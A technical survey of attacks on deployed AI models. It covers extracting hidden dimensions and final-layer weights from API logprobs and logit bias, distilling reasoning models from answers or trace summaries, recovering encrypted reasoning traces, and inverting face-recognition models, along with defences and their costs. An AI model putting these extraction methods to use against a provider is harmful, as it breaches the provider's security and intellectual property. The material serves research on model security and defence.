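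Repeating this for every token gives the full list of logits, up to a constant. The attacker subtracts the average from each list to remove the constant, then looks for the drop in the singular values as before.

With five logprobs per answer, each query covers the reference token and four new ones, so each logit takes 0.25 queries. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-4's, takes 25,000 queries per prompt. An attacker who wants only *h* can avoid most of these queries by tracking slightly more than *h* tokens instead of the whole vocabulary. Carlini and colleagues also covered several prompts at once by setting the biases so that the model kept generating the same token. Each repetition lengthened the text, so it counted as a new prompt with its own five logprobs.

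They then asked what would happen if providers restricted the API further. In one version, it returned only the top token's logprob and allowed no bias except −1. A token with that bias becomes less likely, so the top token becomes slightly more likely. If the top logprob is *y* without the bias and *y*′ with it, the other token's original probability is

*p* = (1 − exp(*y* − *y*′)) / (1 − 1/*e*).

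The top logprob rises by 0.065 for a token with a probability of 10%, but by only 0.0000006 for a token with a probability of one in a million, so rounding can easily hide the smaller change. This attack takes one query per logit but is the least precise in the table below.

In a stricter version, the API returns no logprobs, so the attacker sees only which token the model chooses. The attacker can still measure the gap between a token's logit and the reference token's by finding the smallest bias that makes the token overtake the reference. Bisection on one token at a time takes about 10 queries per logit.

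Biasing many tokens at once is more efficient. If the model chooses token *k*, then *z*ₖ + *b*ₖ is at least as large as the biased logit of every other token, so a single answer yields as many as 300 inequalities, each of which narrows the possible range of some logits. An answer is most informative when every token is about equally likely to be chosen, and choosing biases to approach this reduced the number of queries to 3.7 per logit. An answer with about 300 possible outcomes carries only about 8 bits, which leaves little room for improvement. Carlini and colleagues calculated that their attack would be within a factor of two of the best possible one if logits were spread evenly over their range.

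| What the API allows | Queries per logit | Bits of precision | Queries for 100,000 logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five logprobs and logit bias | 0.25 | 23.0 | 25,000 |
| Top logprob and a bias of −1 | 1.0 | 6.1 | 100,000 |
| Logit bias on many tokens, no logprobs | 3.7 | 18.0 | 370,000 |
| Logit bias on one token at a time, no logprobs | 10.0 | 7.2 | 1,000,000 |

The query counts can't be compared directly because the attacks differ so much in precision. The best attack without logprobs takes almost four times as many queries as the attack with one logprob, but its results are far more precise. Restricting the logprobs increased the number of queries the attack needed but didn't stop it, because customers could still set a logit bias.

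If the provider also removed the logit bias, the attacker would have to estimate probabilities by repeating prompts. Measuring a probability of one in a million to within 10% would take about 100 million repetitions.

### What the attack recovered from OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's permission to attack five models available on 1 January 2024. They used the top five logprobs with logit bias.

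| Model | *h* | Queries to find *h* | Cost of finding *h* | Cost of copying the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Under 4 million | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

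OpenAI confirmed that all five values of *h* were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the two for GPT-3.5. Copying the last layer took under 20 million queries for ada and under 40 million for babbage. The typical errors were 0.0005 and 0.0007, again after choosing the best *G*. The researchers did not copy the last layer of the other three models, to keep the weights secure, and they deleted the data they had collected.

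The researchers also used the logits to work out which normalization method ada and babbage used. Language models usually rescale the hidden state just before the last layer, by one of two common methods, LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the hidden state, which removes one direction of variation. When the researchers subtracted the average list of logits from each list, the number of large singular values fell by one for both models, which showed that they used LayerNorm.

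Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently discovered the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 lists of logprobs from a later version of gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650, but they guessed that the true *h* was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted answers can only make the estimate too high. Most known models with *h* = 4,096 have about 7 billion weights, so they suggested that gpt-3.5-turbo used a similar number for each token.

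The guess of 4,096, a power of two, is weaker than the measurement of 4,600. Carlini and colleagues found that babbage-002 has a hidden dimension of 1,536, which is not a power of two, and OpenAI confirmed that value. About 500 of the 6,000 lists would have to be corrupt to turn 4,096 into 4,600. In a later paper, the same team used 4,650 as an upper limit.

OpenAI's API could give different answers to the same query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. An attacker who mixed answers from two copies would get the wrong logits. To tell the copies apart, Finlayson and colleagues left the two most likely tokens unbiased in every query. The gap between those tokens' logprobs differed slightly from copy to copy, so it identified which one had answered. They estimated that four copies would increase the cost of mapping a model like gpt-3.5-turbo from about $500 to $2,700.

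They also showed that an attacker needs the full number of queries only for the first *h* lists. After that, the logits of *h* tokens determine the rest of any new list, just as the logits of A and B determined those of C, D and E. For a model with 100,000 tokens and *h* = 4,096, the best attack without logprobs then needs about 15,000 queries per list instead of 370,000. Someone who had collected the first *h* lists could publish them for others to use.

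### Defences and their costs

A provider can stop these attacks by removing logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues knew of no other way to recover full lists of logits from such an API. But customers would lose a useful control over what the model writes. Carlini and colleagues suggest replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the customer wants to ban. The provider would have to limit the length of the list if it also returned logprobs. Otherwise a customer could ban the most likely tokens a few at a time and read the logprobs of the tokens that replaced them.

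Allowing either logit bias or logprobs in a query, but not both, preserves more of the API's usefulness. OpenAI set a precedent in 2023 when it stopped customers from combining logprobs with an option that repeated the prompt in the answer. But Carlini and colleagues estimated that their attack was ten times cheaper with both settings. At that rate, copying babbage's last layer without logprobs would have cost about $120, which would deter few attackers.

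Adding random noise to the logits makes the copy less accurate but also makes the logprobs less useful to honest customers. The noise would have to stay the same each time a prompt was repeated, or an attacker could average it away. Ordinary rounding of the weights is not enough, since Carlini and colleagues found the same *h* with the same number of queries after reducing LLaMA-7B's weights from 16 bits to 8 and then 4.

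Another option is to limit how many logit-bias queries a customer can make for each prompt, because the attack needs at least *h* logits per prompt. A limit based on the model's own *h* would reveal *h* to anyone who found the limit, so the provider would have to choose it independently and also remember every prompt each customer had sent. An attacker could spread the queries over Sybil accounts, and catching that would mean pooling all customers' records, which creates a privacy risk. The provider could instead use software to detect suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have often found ways around existing versions.

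Providers could also change the model. The attack works because *h* is smaller than the vocabulary, so a wider, non-linear layer before the logits would defeat it. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the final matrix would then need at least 10 billion weights, more than LLaMA-7B has in total. A smaller change is to add false columns to *W* and feed them random numbers. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have an *h* of 1,024 instead of 768 this way. This misleads the attacker about the model's width but doesn't stop them from getting the logits.

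The two teams disagreed about whether providers should do any of this. Carlini and colleagues treated the leak as a vulnerability and reported it to the affected companies before publishing. Finlayson and colleagues saw it as a feature, because customers can use it to check what a provider is selling them. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the set of possible logit lists stays the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the set changes too, the provider has retrained the last layer or replaced the model. The same test could expose a company reselling an open model in breach of its licence.

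### What the APIs offer now

In response to the work of Carlini and colleagues, OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the logprobs its API returned, which blocked the attacks that relied on both. Carlini and colleagues say that Google also changed its API in response, but they do not say which defences it introduced.

*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker could still use logit bias to find any token's logprob after OpenAI's change. The attacker reads the top token's logprob without any bias, then uses bisection to find the smallest bias that makes the model choose the target token. The target token's logprob is the top token's logprob minus that bias. Nazir and colleagues aim to reconstruct a hidden prompt rather than the weights.

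In May 2026, OpenAI still documented both logprobs and a logit bias from −100 to 100. But in October 2026, *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for chat models, warned that support for settings varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, and in July 2025 its guide listed logprobs and logit bias among the settings that reasoning models did not support.

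In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who tried each setting reported that gpt-5-chat-latest accepted logit bias but not logprobs. That is enough access for the attack that takes 3.7 queries per logit. OpenAI scheduled the model for shutdown in July 2026, and the GPT-3.5 models from the original experiments for September and October. Older models such as GPT-4.1, which do not write a reasoning trace, are still available and have no shutdown date.

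These attacks can't be run against reasoning models that accept neither setting. It isn't clear whether providers withhold the settings for security or for technical reasons. Hiding the logits can also protect other information. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answer questions about images and found that the top logits can reveal details of an image unrelated to the question.

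### Narrowing down the unknown matrix

An attacker with enough logits can also determine part of *G*. LayerNorm and RMSNorm both rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, so all the hidden states lie on a sphere, apart from small corrections. Multiplying by *W* stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and every list of logits is a point on its surface. The shape of the ellipsoid shows how far *W* stretches each direction, which gives the attacker the missing lengths and angles and leaves unknown only a rotation that queries can't reveal.

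If *h* is 2, the ellipsoid is an ellipse whose equation has five unknown coefficients, so five prompts are enough to determine it. In general, determining the ellipsoid takes *h*(*h* + 3)/2 prompts, or 8.4 million for a model with *h* = 4,096. Copying the layer up to *G* takes only 4,096 prompts for the same model. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the method on Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million weights, but considered it impractical for large commercial models.

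Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculated what it would cost in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. They used OpenAI's September 2025 prices for the first two models below and priced the third, an open model, as if it cost as much to query as GPT-4 Turbo.

| Model | *h* | Prompts needed | Cost of the queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 |
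| gpt-3.5-turbo | At most 4,650 | 10.8 million | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | $16.5 million |

The attacker also has to fit an ellipsoid to the answers. With known methods, the computing time grows as the sixth power of *h*, so doubling *h* multiplies it by 64. The researchers recovered the ellipsoid accurately for a model with a million weights and *h* = 64. From their timings, they estimated that fitting one for a model with 70 billion weights would take thousands of years on 64 processors, though they warned that this was only a rough guide. Their attempts to save time by approximating made the results useless.

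For LLaMA-7B, the ellipsoid would supply only about half of the 16.8 million unknown numbers in *G*, or roughly 0.1% of the model's weights. The 2025 paper focuses more on how the difficulty of extracting the ellipsoid could be useful. Nobody has found a practical way to produce logprobs on a large model's ellipsoid without its weights, so a list of logprobs can serve as proof of which model produced it. In tests on open models, the method could distinguish the finished version of Olmo 2 from a version saved shortly before the end of training. The method requires the provider to return logprobs, and by late 2025 OpenAI was the only major company that did, for a handful of models.

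An attacker might also be able to find *G* from the way the weights are stored. Providers often store each weight in only 4 or 8 bits, which limits the values it can take. Probably only one of the possible matrices *W*·*G* would fit those values. However, no known method can efficiently solve every case of this class of search problem, and Carlini and colleagues did not attempt the search.

### Why the attack stops at one layer

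The exact attacks on small ReLU networks worked upwards from the first layer. An attacker who starts with the last layer of a language model can calculate the hidden state for any prompt, up to the unknown *G*. But the hidden state is the combined output of all the earlier layers, which include attention and other non-linear steps, so the attacker can't separate those layers with linear algebra. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go further.

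The last layer has little value without the others. Its width gives a rough idea of the model's size, which companies often keep secret. Finlayson and colleagues argued that this would not help a competitor improve its own model. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences, although they thought the weights might make other attacks more effective. They left open whether attacks like theirs are more dangerous to a provider than distillation, in which a competitor trains a surrogate on the model's answers.

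## Can a model's abilities be copied from its answers alone?

An attacker who sees only a model's answers can train a surrogate to give similar ones. This works without logits and on models far too large for the exact attacks, but the surrogate usually learns only part of the target's ability. How much it learns depends largely on whether the target's answers include the intermediate reasoning steps.

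### Training a surrogate

The attacker sends inputs to the target model, trains a surrogate model on the answers, and then measures the surrogate's accuracy and fidelity on new inputs.

An attacker can copy a model using inputs that don't resemble its training data. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2019) copied image classifiers by sending them random images from unrelated collections. The copies performed well even when their architecture differed from the target's. A reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service cost as little as $30.

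An attacker can also prepare adversarial inputs offline on a surrogate, then send them to the target. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) did this in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, and a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84% of their adversarial inputs. An attack transfers when the two models make similar mistakes, so it becomes less reliable as their training and design diverge. The attacker can't be sure an input works on the target without trying it.

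### From classifiers to language models

With a language model, the inputs are prompts and the answers are text. Researchers call the target the teacher and the surrogate the student. The attacker usually starts with an open model and fine-tunes it to minimise

*L* = −Σᵢ Σₜ ln *P*(*r*ᵢₜ | *q*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ,₍<ₜ₎)

where *q*ᵢ is a prompt, *r*ᵢₜ is token *t* of the teacher's response, *r*ᵢ,₍<ₜ₎ is the response up to that token, and *P* is the probability the student assigns. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 50%, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At 5% it adds 3.0, so training changes the student most where the teacher's choice surprises it.

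Text also carries information about the probabilities the API withholds. Suppose that at some point the teacher writes "so" 70% of the time and "thus" 30%. A student that gives "so" a probability of *s* has an average loss of −0.7 ln *s* − 0.3 ln(1 − *s*), which is lowest when *s* is 0.7. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that if the teacher samples from its unaltered probabilities, training on its text gives the same gradient on average as training on the probabilities themselves. Withholding logprobs makes distillation noisier, but the student still moves towards the same distribution.

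### Why working teaches more than answers

A bare answer such as "42" gives the student model one or two tokens to learn from and does not show how to reach the answer. A reasoning trace breaks the problem into steps, each of which follows from the text before it. The student may already be able to do most of these steps separately, and it can write out its own steps when given a new problem.

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, compared training on a model's final answers with training on its full reasoning traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights, on responses to 10,000 questions from DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model whose traces anyone can read. Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored 28.3% on JEEBench, a set of hard physics, chemistry and mathematics problems. Fine-tuning on R1's final answers lowered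 its score to 21.6%, whereas fine-tuning on R1's full traces raised it to 43.7%. R1 itself scored 87.1%.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google hide the full traces of their reasoning models and return a summary with the answer. Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues note in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) that summaries reduce latency. According to Javaheri and colleagues, summaries also help stop models from revealing memorised passwords and API keys. Providers would therefore have reasons to summarise traces even if this did nothing to hinder distillation.

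### Testing nine restrictions on the output

*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine ways of changing a teacher model's responses before the attacker receives them. The teacher was Qwen3-14B with its separate reasoning mode switched off, so any working appeared in the response itself. The attacker sent it 10,000 prompts once each (3,000 on mathematics, 3,000 on programming and 4,000 of other kinds) and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the responses it received.

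Three of the defences had a second model paraphrase the responses, with increasing freedom. Three replaced 5%, 15% or 30% of the responses with plausible but wrong ones. Two cut off responses after 512 or 1,024 tokens, and one removed the reasoning and returned only the final answer or, for programming, the code.

The table shows the strongest version of each defence. MATH-500 consists of competition problems and HumanEval+ of short Python tasks, while MT-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 10. The last column gives the teacher's own MATH-500 score with the defence in place, as a measure of how much the defence worsens answers for honest users. All but the first and last figures in that column are calculated from the percentage losses Jiang reports.

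| Defence | Student, MATH-500 | Student, HumanEval+ | Student, MT-Bench | Teacher, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | 78.4% |
| Heavy paraphrasing | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 72% |
| 30% wrong responses | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 60% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 68% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 12.6% |

Removing the reasoning was the only change that made a large difference, and it did so only in mathematics. Jiang suggests that programming was unaffected because a working function shows how to solve the problem even without an explanation. Paraphrasing had the worst trade-off, because it did not weaken the student but introduced errors into the teacher's code, reducing the teacher's HumanEval+ score from 98.8% to about 87%.

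Removing the teacher's working should not by itself have cut the teacher's own score to 12.6%, because the teacher still worked through each problem first. The removal step probably also lost or damaged many final answers. If so, the student trained on bad answers too, and 31.4% overstates the protection from hiding the reasoning alone. Commercial reasoning models also tend to include a short worked solution in their final answers, so hiding their traces removes less than this defence did.

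The apparent failure of the other eight defences should also be treated with caution. Zhang and colleagues measured the same student at 71.2% on MATH-500 before any training. The two test set-ups may differ, but the comparison suggests that the student had little to gain in mathematics from this teacher even without a defence, so the defences had little improvement to prevent. Jiang also tested only one teacher and one student, both from the Qwen family, and copying between families may be harder.

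### Rebuilding hidden reasoning

An attacker who receives only a model's answers and summaries of its reasoning can try to reconstruct the full reasoning. The reconstruction doesn't have to match what the original model wrote, as long as it reaches the right answer by steps the attacker's own model can learn from.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate model, which they call an inversion model, to do this. They collected traces from an open reasoning model and had another model condense each one into a summary resembling those from OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. The inversion model learned to write the full trace given the question, the answer and the summary. They then gave it GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries for 10,000 other questions and trained student models on the traces it produced. The queries to GPT-5.4 mini cost $173.

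The original traces came from two open models, R1 and a much weaker one with 1.5 billion weights. The table shows the results for the Qwen student.

| What the student trained on | MATH-500 | JEEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.2% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers | 68.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini's answers and summaries | 19.8% | 1.6% |
| The weak open model's own traces | 63.2% | 19.7% |
| Synthetic traces, using the weak open model | 73.2% | 31.6% |
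| R1's own traces | 72.2% | 43.7% |
| Synthetic traces, using R1 | 76.0% | 43.7% |

Training directly on summaries made the student much worse, so returning summaries defeats the simplest form of copying. Training on the synthetic traces worked much better, but with the weak open model it improved on the untrained student by only 2.0 and 3.3 points. Gains were larger with R1, which is about as capable as GPT-5.4 mini. An attacker with R1 could have trained directly on its traces and got the same JEEBench score without querying GPT-5.4 mini. With a Llama student, R1's own traces did better than the synthetic ones on both benchmarks.

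Zhang and colleagues expect their method to be most useful when the target is much stronger than any model whose traces the attacker can read. The closest test of this used R1 as the target and the weak open model to train the inversion model. The student's score on JEEBench rose from 28.3% to 36.3%, about half the improvement it got from R1's real traces. Most of that gain depended on the summaries. With R1's answers but no summaries, the student reached only 29.7%.

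More queries also helped. With an inversion model trained using R1, the student's JEEBench score rose from 38.8% to 44.5% as the number of queries to GPT-5.4 mini increased from 5,000 to 15,000. The gains were already slowing, and the student was still well below GPT-5.4 mini's score of 85.1%.

### Adding reinforcement learning

A competitor who copies a model through distillation will probably then train the copy with reinforcement learning, as companies usually do. In this stage, the model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Javaheri and colleagues argue that tests of defences should include this stage.

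Reinforcement learning depends on the student sometimes succeeding. If it solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the student's chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is one in 10,000, the chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1.3%, so reinforcement learning rarely has a success to reinforce. If *p* rises to 1%, that chance becomes 72%. Distillation can produce this initial improvement because its loss is very large wherever the student assigns almost no probability to something the teacher wrote. Reinforcement learning can then train the student to succeed routinely instead of occasionally.

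Combining distillation with reinforcement learning worked best in most of the small models Javaheri and colleagues tested. Llama-3.2-3B, which has 3 billion weights, averaged 19.8% on three mathematics benchmarks after distillation alone, 24.3% after reinforcement learning alone and 30.5% after both. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the scores were 61.1%, 64.6% and 65.1%, so adding distillation to reinforcement learning raised the average by only 0.5 percentage points.

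They then tested whether summaries protect a teacher from an attacker who uses both. They had one model summarise the traces of an open teacher, Qwen2.5-14B after reinforcement learning, and asked a small general-purpose model to expand the summaries into full solutions. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' inversion model, this one needed no special training. Immediately after distillation, a Llama student trained on the rebuilt traces averaged 14.9%, compared with 19.8% for one trained on the originals. Reinforcement learning changed the comparison:

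| Training | GSM8K (easier) | Minerva Math (harder) | MATH-500 (harder) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 40.7% | 17.3% | 14.8% |
| Original traces first | 48.7% | 23.6% | 19.4% |
| Traces rebuilt from summaries first | 36.7% | 22.5% | 21.0% |

On the two harder benchmarks, the rebuilt traces were as useful as the originals. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they made the student perform worse than it would have without any copying. A second round of distillation and reinforcement learning removed that deficit, but a gap of about 2 points then appeared on the harder problems. The improvement came from the summaries, since students trained on solutions the small model wrote without them did not improve.

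The same attack worked on summaries from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6. To compare rebuilt traces with real ones, Javaheri and colleagues recovered the real traces through a weakness in how APIs protect hidden reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI return this reasoning with the answer in signed or encrypted form, and Panfilov and colleagues had discovered that a weaker model from the same family could read it out. Over 99% of the recovered traces matched the length the provider had reported. Javaheri and colleagues couldn't make the comparison for Gemini because Google had already fixed the weakness. For the other two models, students trained on real and rebuilt traces performed similarly after reinforcement learning.

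However, none of the students came close to copying a commercial model. The one trained on Claude Sonnet 4.6's full traces averaged 29.1% after reinforcement learning, slightly less than the 30.5% achieved with the much smaller open teacher. The students were probably limited by their own size, since the better teacher gave no better result. The evidence that summaries fail also comes almost entirely from one student model, Llama-3.2-3B, and from mathematics. Qwen students reached the same final score whether they had learned from full traces, rebuilt traces or none.

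### Making the reasoning hard to learn from

Some defences leave the reasoning visible but alter it so that a student learns little from it. The best known is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025. As the teacher writes, the defence uses a smaller stand-in for the student to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a student that trained on it. It then picks the token using altered logits,

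*z*ᵢ + *λ*Δᵢ

where Δᵢ is the estimated harm from token *i* and *λ* sets the strength of the defence. If two tokens have logits of 2.0 and 1.8, the teacher prefers the first by 55% to 45%. Adding 0.5 to the second because it would do more harm makes the second the favourite, by 57% to 43%. Both tokens may be reasonable, but thousands of such choices make a trace that misleads the student.

The defence makes the teacher worse too. Libon and colleagues found that it lowered the teacher's accuracy by about 20% while lowering the student's by about 40%. Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation*, found that the defended teacher could also produce meaningless fragments or switch languages in the middle of an English problem, sometimes while still reaching the right answer. Testing only the accuracy of answers would miss this damage,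 which matters to anyone who reads the reasoning. Running the stand-in model at every token also makes responses slower and more expensive.

Dao and colleagues shift most of the defence's work to training. They leave the teacher unchanged and add a small component that adjusts its logits to favour tokens that make imitation harder but stay close to the teacher's normal choices. The provider can set the defence's strength from 0 to 1 without retraining. The researchers report that accuracy and fluency stay near the original while imitation becomes substantially less successful. They designed the defence against an attacker who trains only by imitating full traces, without reinforcement learning afterwards.

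In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to rewrite each of the teacher's reasoning traces so that the answer stays correct but the steps are poor training material. Another model proposed instructions for the rewriting, and the researchers kept those that most harmed the performance of a set of test student models. Students trained on the rewritten traces scored below 20% on both GSM8K and a set of competition problems, a reduction of up to 61.3% compared with clean traces. The teacher's accuracy rose by about 3% on GSM8K and 22% on the competition problems.

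Honest users of a commercial model are unlikely to see that improvement. The teacher had 7 billion weights and the model rewriting its traces had 120 billion, so the rewriter could correct the teacher's mistakes. A company protecting its best model has no stronger model to do the rewriting. It would also have to pay to run a second model on every response.

Rewriting withstood two attempts to get around it. The students did even worse when the attacker paraphrased the traces first, and giving more weight to the most informative steps didn't help either. But an attacker can discard the traces and rebuild the reasoning from the answers, which the defence deliberately keeps correct. Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes their method immune to any defence of this kind, although they did not test it against rewriting.

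The same technique can mark a model's output so that its owner can recognise a copy. Ma and colleagues inserted a secret association between a trigger and a response into 10% of the traces, then checked whether students had learned it. Using 20 test prompts, they detected at least 99% of copies for each of three student models, with false alarms in at most 2% of trials. The mark could help a provider prove that its model was copied, but it doesn't prevent copying.

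### What counts as breaking a defence

Researchers disagree about how capable an attacker a defence should withstand. Most published tests assume an attacker who sends each prompt once and trains on every response unchanged. Libon and colleagues argue that a claim of protection means little unless it specifies the attacker's query budget, number of different prompts and available API features. Good prompts are harder to obtain than extra queries, so an attacker with a fixed set of prompts may well send each one several times.

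To show how much these assumptions matter, they repeated the original test of antidistillation sampling with 5,231 GSM8K problems, considering only settings that left the teacher with at least 70% accuracy. Deleting repeated passages from the traces recovered much of the student's lost accuracy without any extra queries.

When the attacker could also ask again after a wrong answer, using twice as many queries as prompts almost completely restored the student's accuracy at the three weakest settings. Retrying requires a way to check answers, which is usually available in mathematics and programming. At the prices Zhang and colleagues paid for 10,000 queries, doubling the number would add only $173.

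Libon and colleagues consider it fair to assume that an attacker can retry some queries, because honest users need to as well. They propose giving the attacker as many queries as an honest user would need to get correct answers, which is two per problem on average if the defended model is right half the time. With that budget, the stronger settings of antidistillation sampling also lost nearly all their effect.

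Some APIs let the customer write the beginning of the model's response. Starting every response with "First" raised the student's accuracy by about 5 points, and with larger query budgets it almost eliminated the effect of the defence at every setting tested. DeepSeek offers this feature, while Anthropic removed it from Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and later models.

Javaheri and colleagues instead test whether the harm survives reinforcement learning. The table shows average scores on three mathematics benchmarks, before and after that stage, for students trained on traces generated with antidistillation sampling. The percentages in the first column are the relative loss in the teacher's accuracy.

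| Traces | Qwen2.5-0.5B, before | Qwen2.5-0.5B, after | Llama-3.2-3B, before | Llama-3.2-3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Undefended | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low strength (10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild strength (30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |

The claim that the defence breaks rests on the Qwen student, for which reinforcement learning erased the harm. But even with undefended traces, this student finished only 0.3 points ahead of one that had skipped distillation, so copying gave it almost no benefit for the defence to take away.

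The Llama student did benefit from undefended traces, by 3.6 points, but at either strength the defence left it below the 24.3% it could have reached without copying. Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, but suggest that the student may have had a worse teacher. They also doubt that any provider would accept a 10% loss in accuracy. Their results are therefore stronger evidence that antidistillation sampling reduces accuracy too much than that reinforcement learning defeats it.

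They also argue more generally against defences that alter individual responses. A researcher who asks for a proof needs the same steps as an attacker who wants to train a model to write proofs, so leaving steps out harms both. A provider usually can't tell from one question which of them is asking, though it may learn more from many questions together. They allow an exception for subjects on which the provider is willing to refuse everyone. Anthropic, for example, blocks cybersecurity questions to Claude Fable 5, which keeps those answers from both competitors and honest security researchers.

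## How are private inputs reconstructed from a model, and how much do the weights help?

Model inversion reveals something about the people whose data trained a model, whereas distillation copies what the model can do. The attacker searches for the input that the model scores highest for a class, such as a person's name. In tests on face-recognition models, attackers without the weights have come close to matching those who had them, but they used tens of thousands of queries per face.

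### Guessing one missing answer

The search is easy when only one field of a record is missing, because the attacker can try every possible value. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) did this in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, using two decision trees that BigML's customers had published. One was trained on a survey about steak, in which 332 people had also said whether they had ever cheated on a partner. The other was trained on a US social survey, in which 16,127 people had said whether they had watched an X-rated film in the past year. The attacker knew most of a person's other answers and guessed the one about cheating or X-rated films.

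An attacker with black-box access saw the tree's predictions and some published error statistics. An attacker with white-box access also saw how many training records had followed each path through the tree, and these counts indicate the more common answer among people like the target.

| Survey and access | "Yes" guesses that were right | "Yes" answers the attack found |
|---|---|---|
| Steak, black-box | 85.7% | 21.1% |
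| Steak, white-box | 100% | 21.1% |
| Social survey, black-box | 38.8% | 1.0% |
| Social survey, white-box | 100% | 0.7% |

The white-box attack used the counts to eliminate false positives, but it identified only about 12 of the 57 people who had admitted cheating and about 20 of the 2,900 who had watched an X-rated film. Its guesses were much less reliable for people outside the training data, so the trees were leaking information about the respondents they were trained on.

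### Searching for a face

A face has far too many possible values to try one by one. Fredrikson and colleagues trained three face-recognition models on photographs of 40 people, each 92 by 112 grey pixels, or 10,304 numbers between 0 and 1. To reconstruct person *y*, they started with a black image and reduced the cost

*c*(*x*) = 1 − *f*ᵧ(*x*)

where *f*ᵧ(*x*) is the model's score for that person. Each step replaced the image *x* with

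*x* − *λ*∇*c*(*x*)

where ∇*c* is the gradient of the cost and *λ* was 0.1. If brightening a pixel by 0.01 would raise the score by 0.0002, the slope is 0.02, so the step brightens that pixel by 0.002.

The researchers then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to compare each reconstruction with five photographs and pick out the same person or say that none matched. For the simplest model, a softmax regression with no hidden layers, 75% of answers were correct. When the target was in the line-up, workers identified them up to 87% of the time. Random guessing would have been right about 17% of the time. The two networks with hidden layers gave blurrier faces that workers recognised less often, although these networks were better at identifying people in photographs.

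| Model | Average steps | Time with gradients | Time without gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | 5.6 | 1.4 seconds | About a minute |
| One hidden layer | 3,096 | 22 minutes | 50–80 days (estimate) |
| Two hidden layers | 4,729 | 12 minutes | 50–80 days (estimate) |

### What a gradient costs in queries

An attacker without the weights can estimate the slope for pixel *j* by changing that pixel alone:

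(*f*ᵧ(*x* + *δe*ⱼ) − *f*ᵧ(*x*)) / *δ*

Here *δ* is a small number and *e*ⱼ is an image that is 1 at pixel *j* and 0 elsewhere. Each step takes one query for the original image and one for each pixel, or 10,305 in total. Fredrikson and colleagues' software used about twice as many, at 70 milliseconds each, so a single step took 24 minutes. At that rate, the 3,096 steps for the network with one hidden layer would take 52 days.

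An attacker can invert the softmax regression with fewer queries by copying it first. The equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues can copy this model exactly with 10,305 queries, because each answer contains scores for all 40 people. Estimating a single gradient takes at least as many queries, and the attacker can calculate every later gradient on the copy. The network with one hidden layer has about 31 million weights, far more than anyone has extracted exactly.

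The attacker can also search over fewer values by using a generator, a program that turns any list of, say, 100 numbers into a realistic face. Estimating the gradient with respect to those numbers takes only 101 queries, however many pixels the face has, so a search of 1,500 steps takes about 150,000 queries instead of 15 million. A generator also helps an attacker who has the weights, but a black-box attack can be impractical without one.

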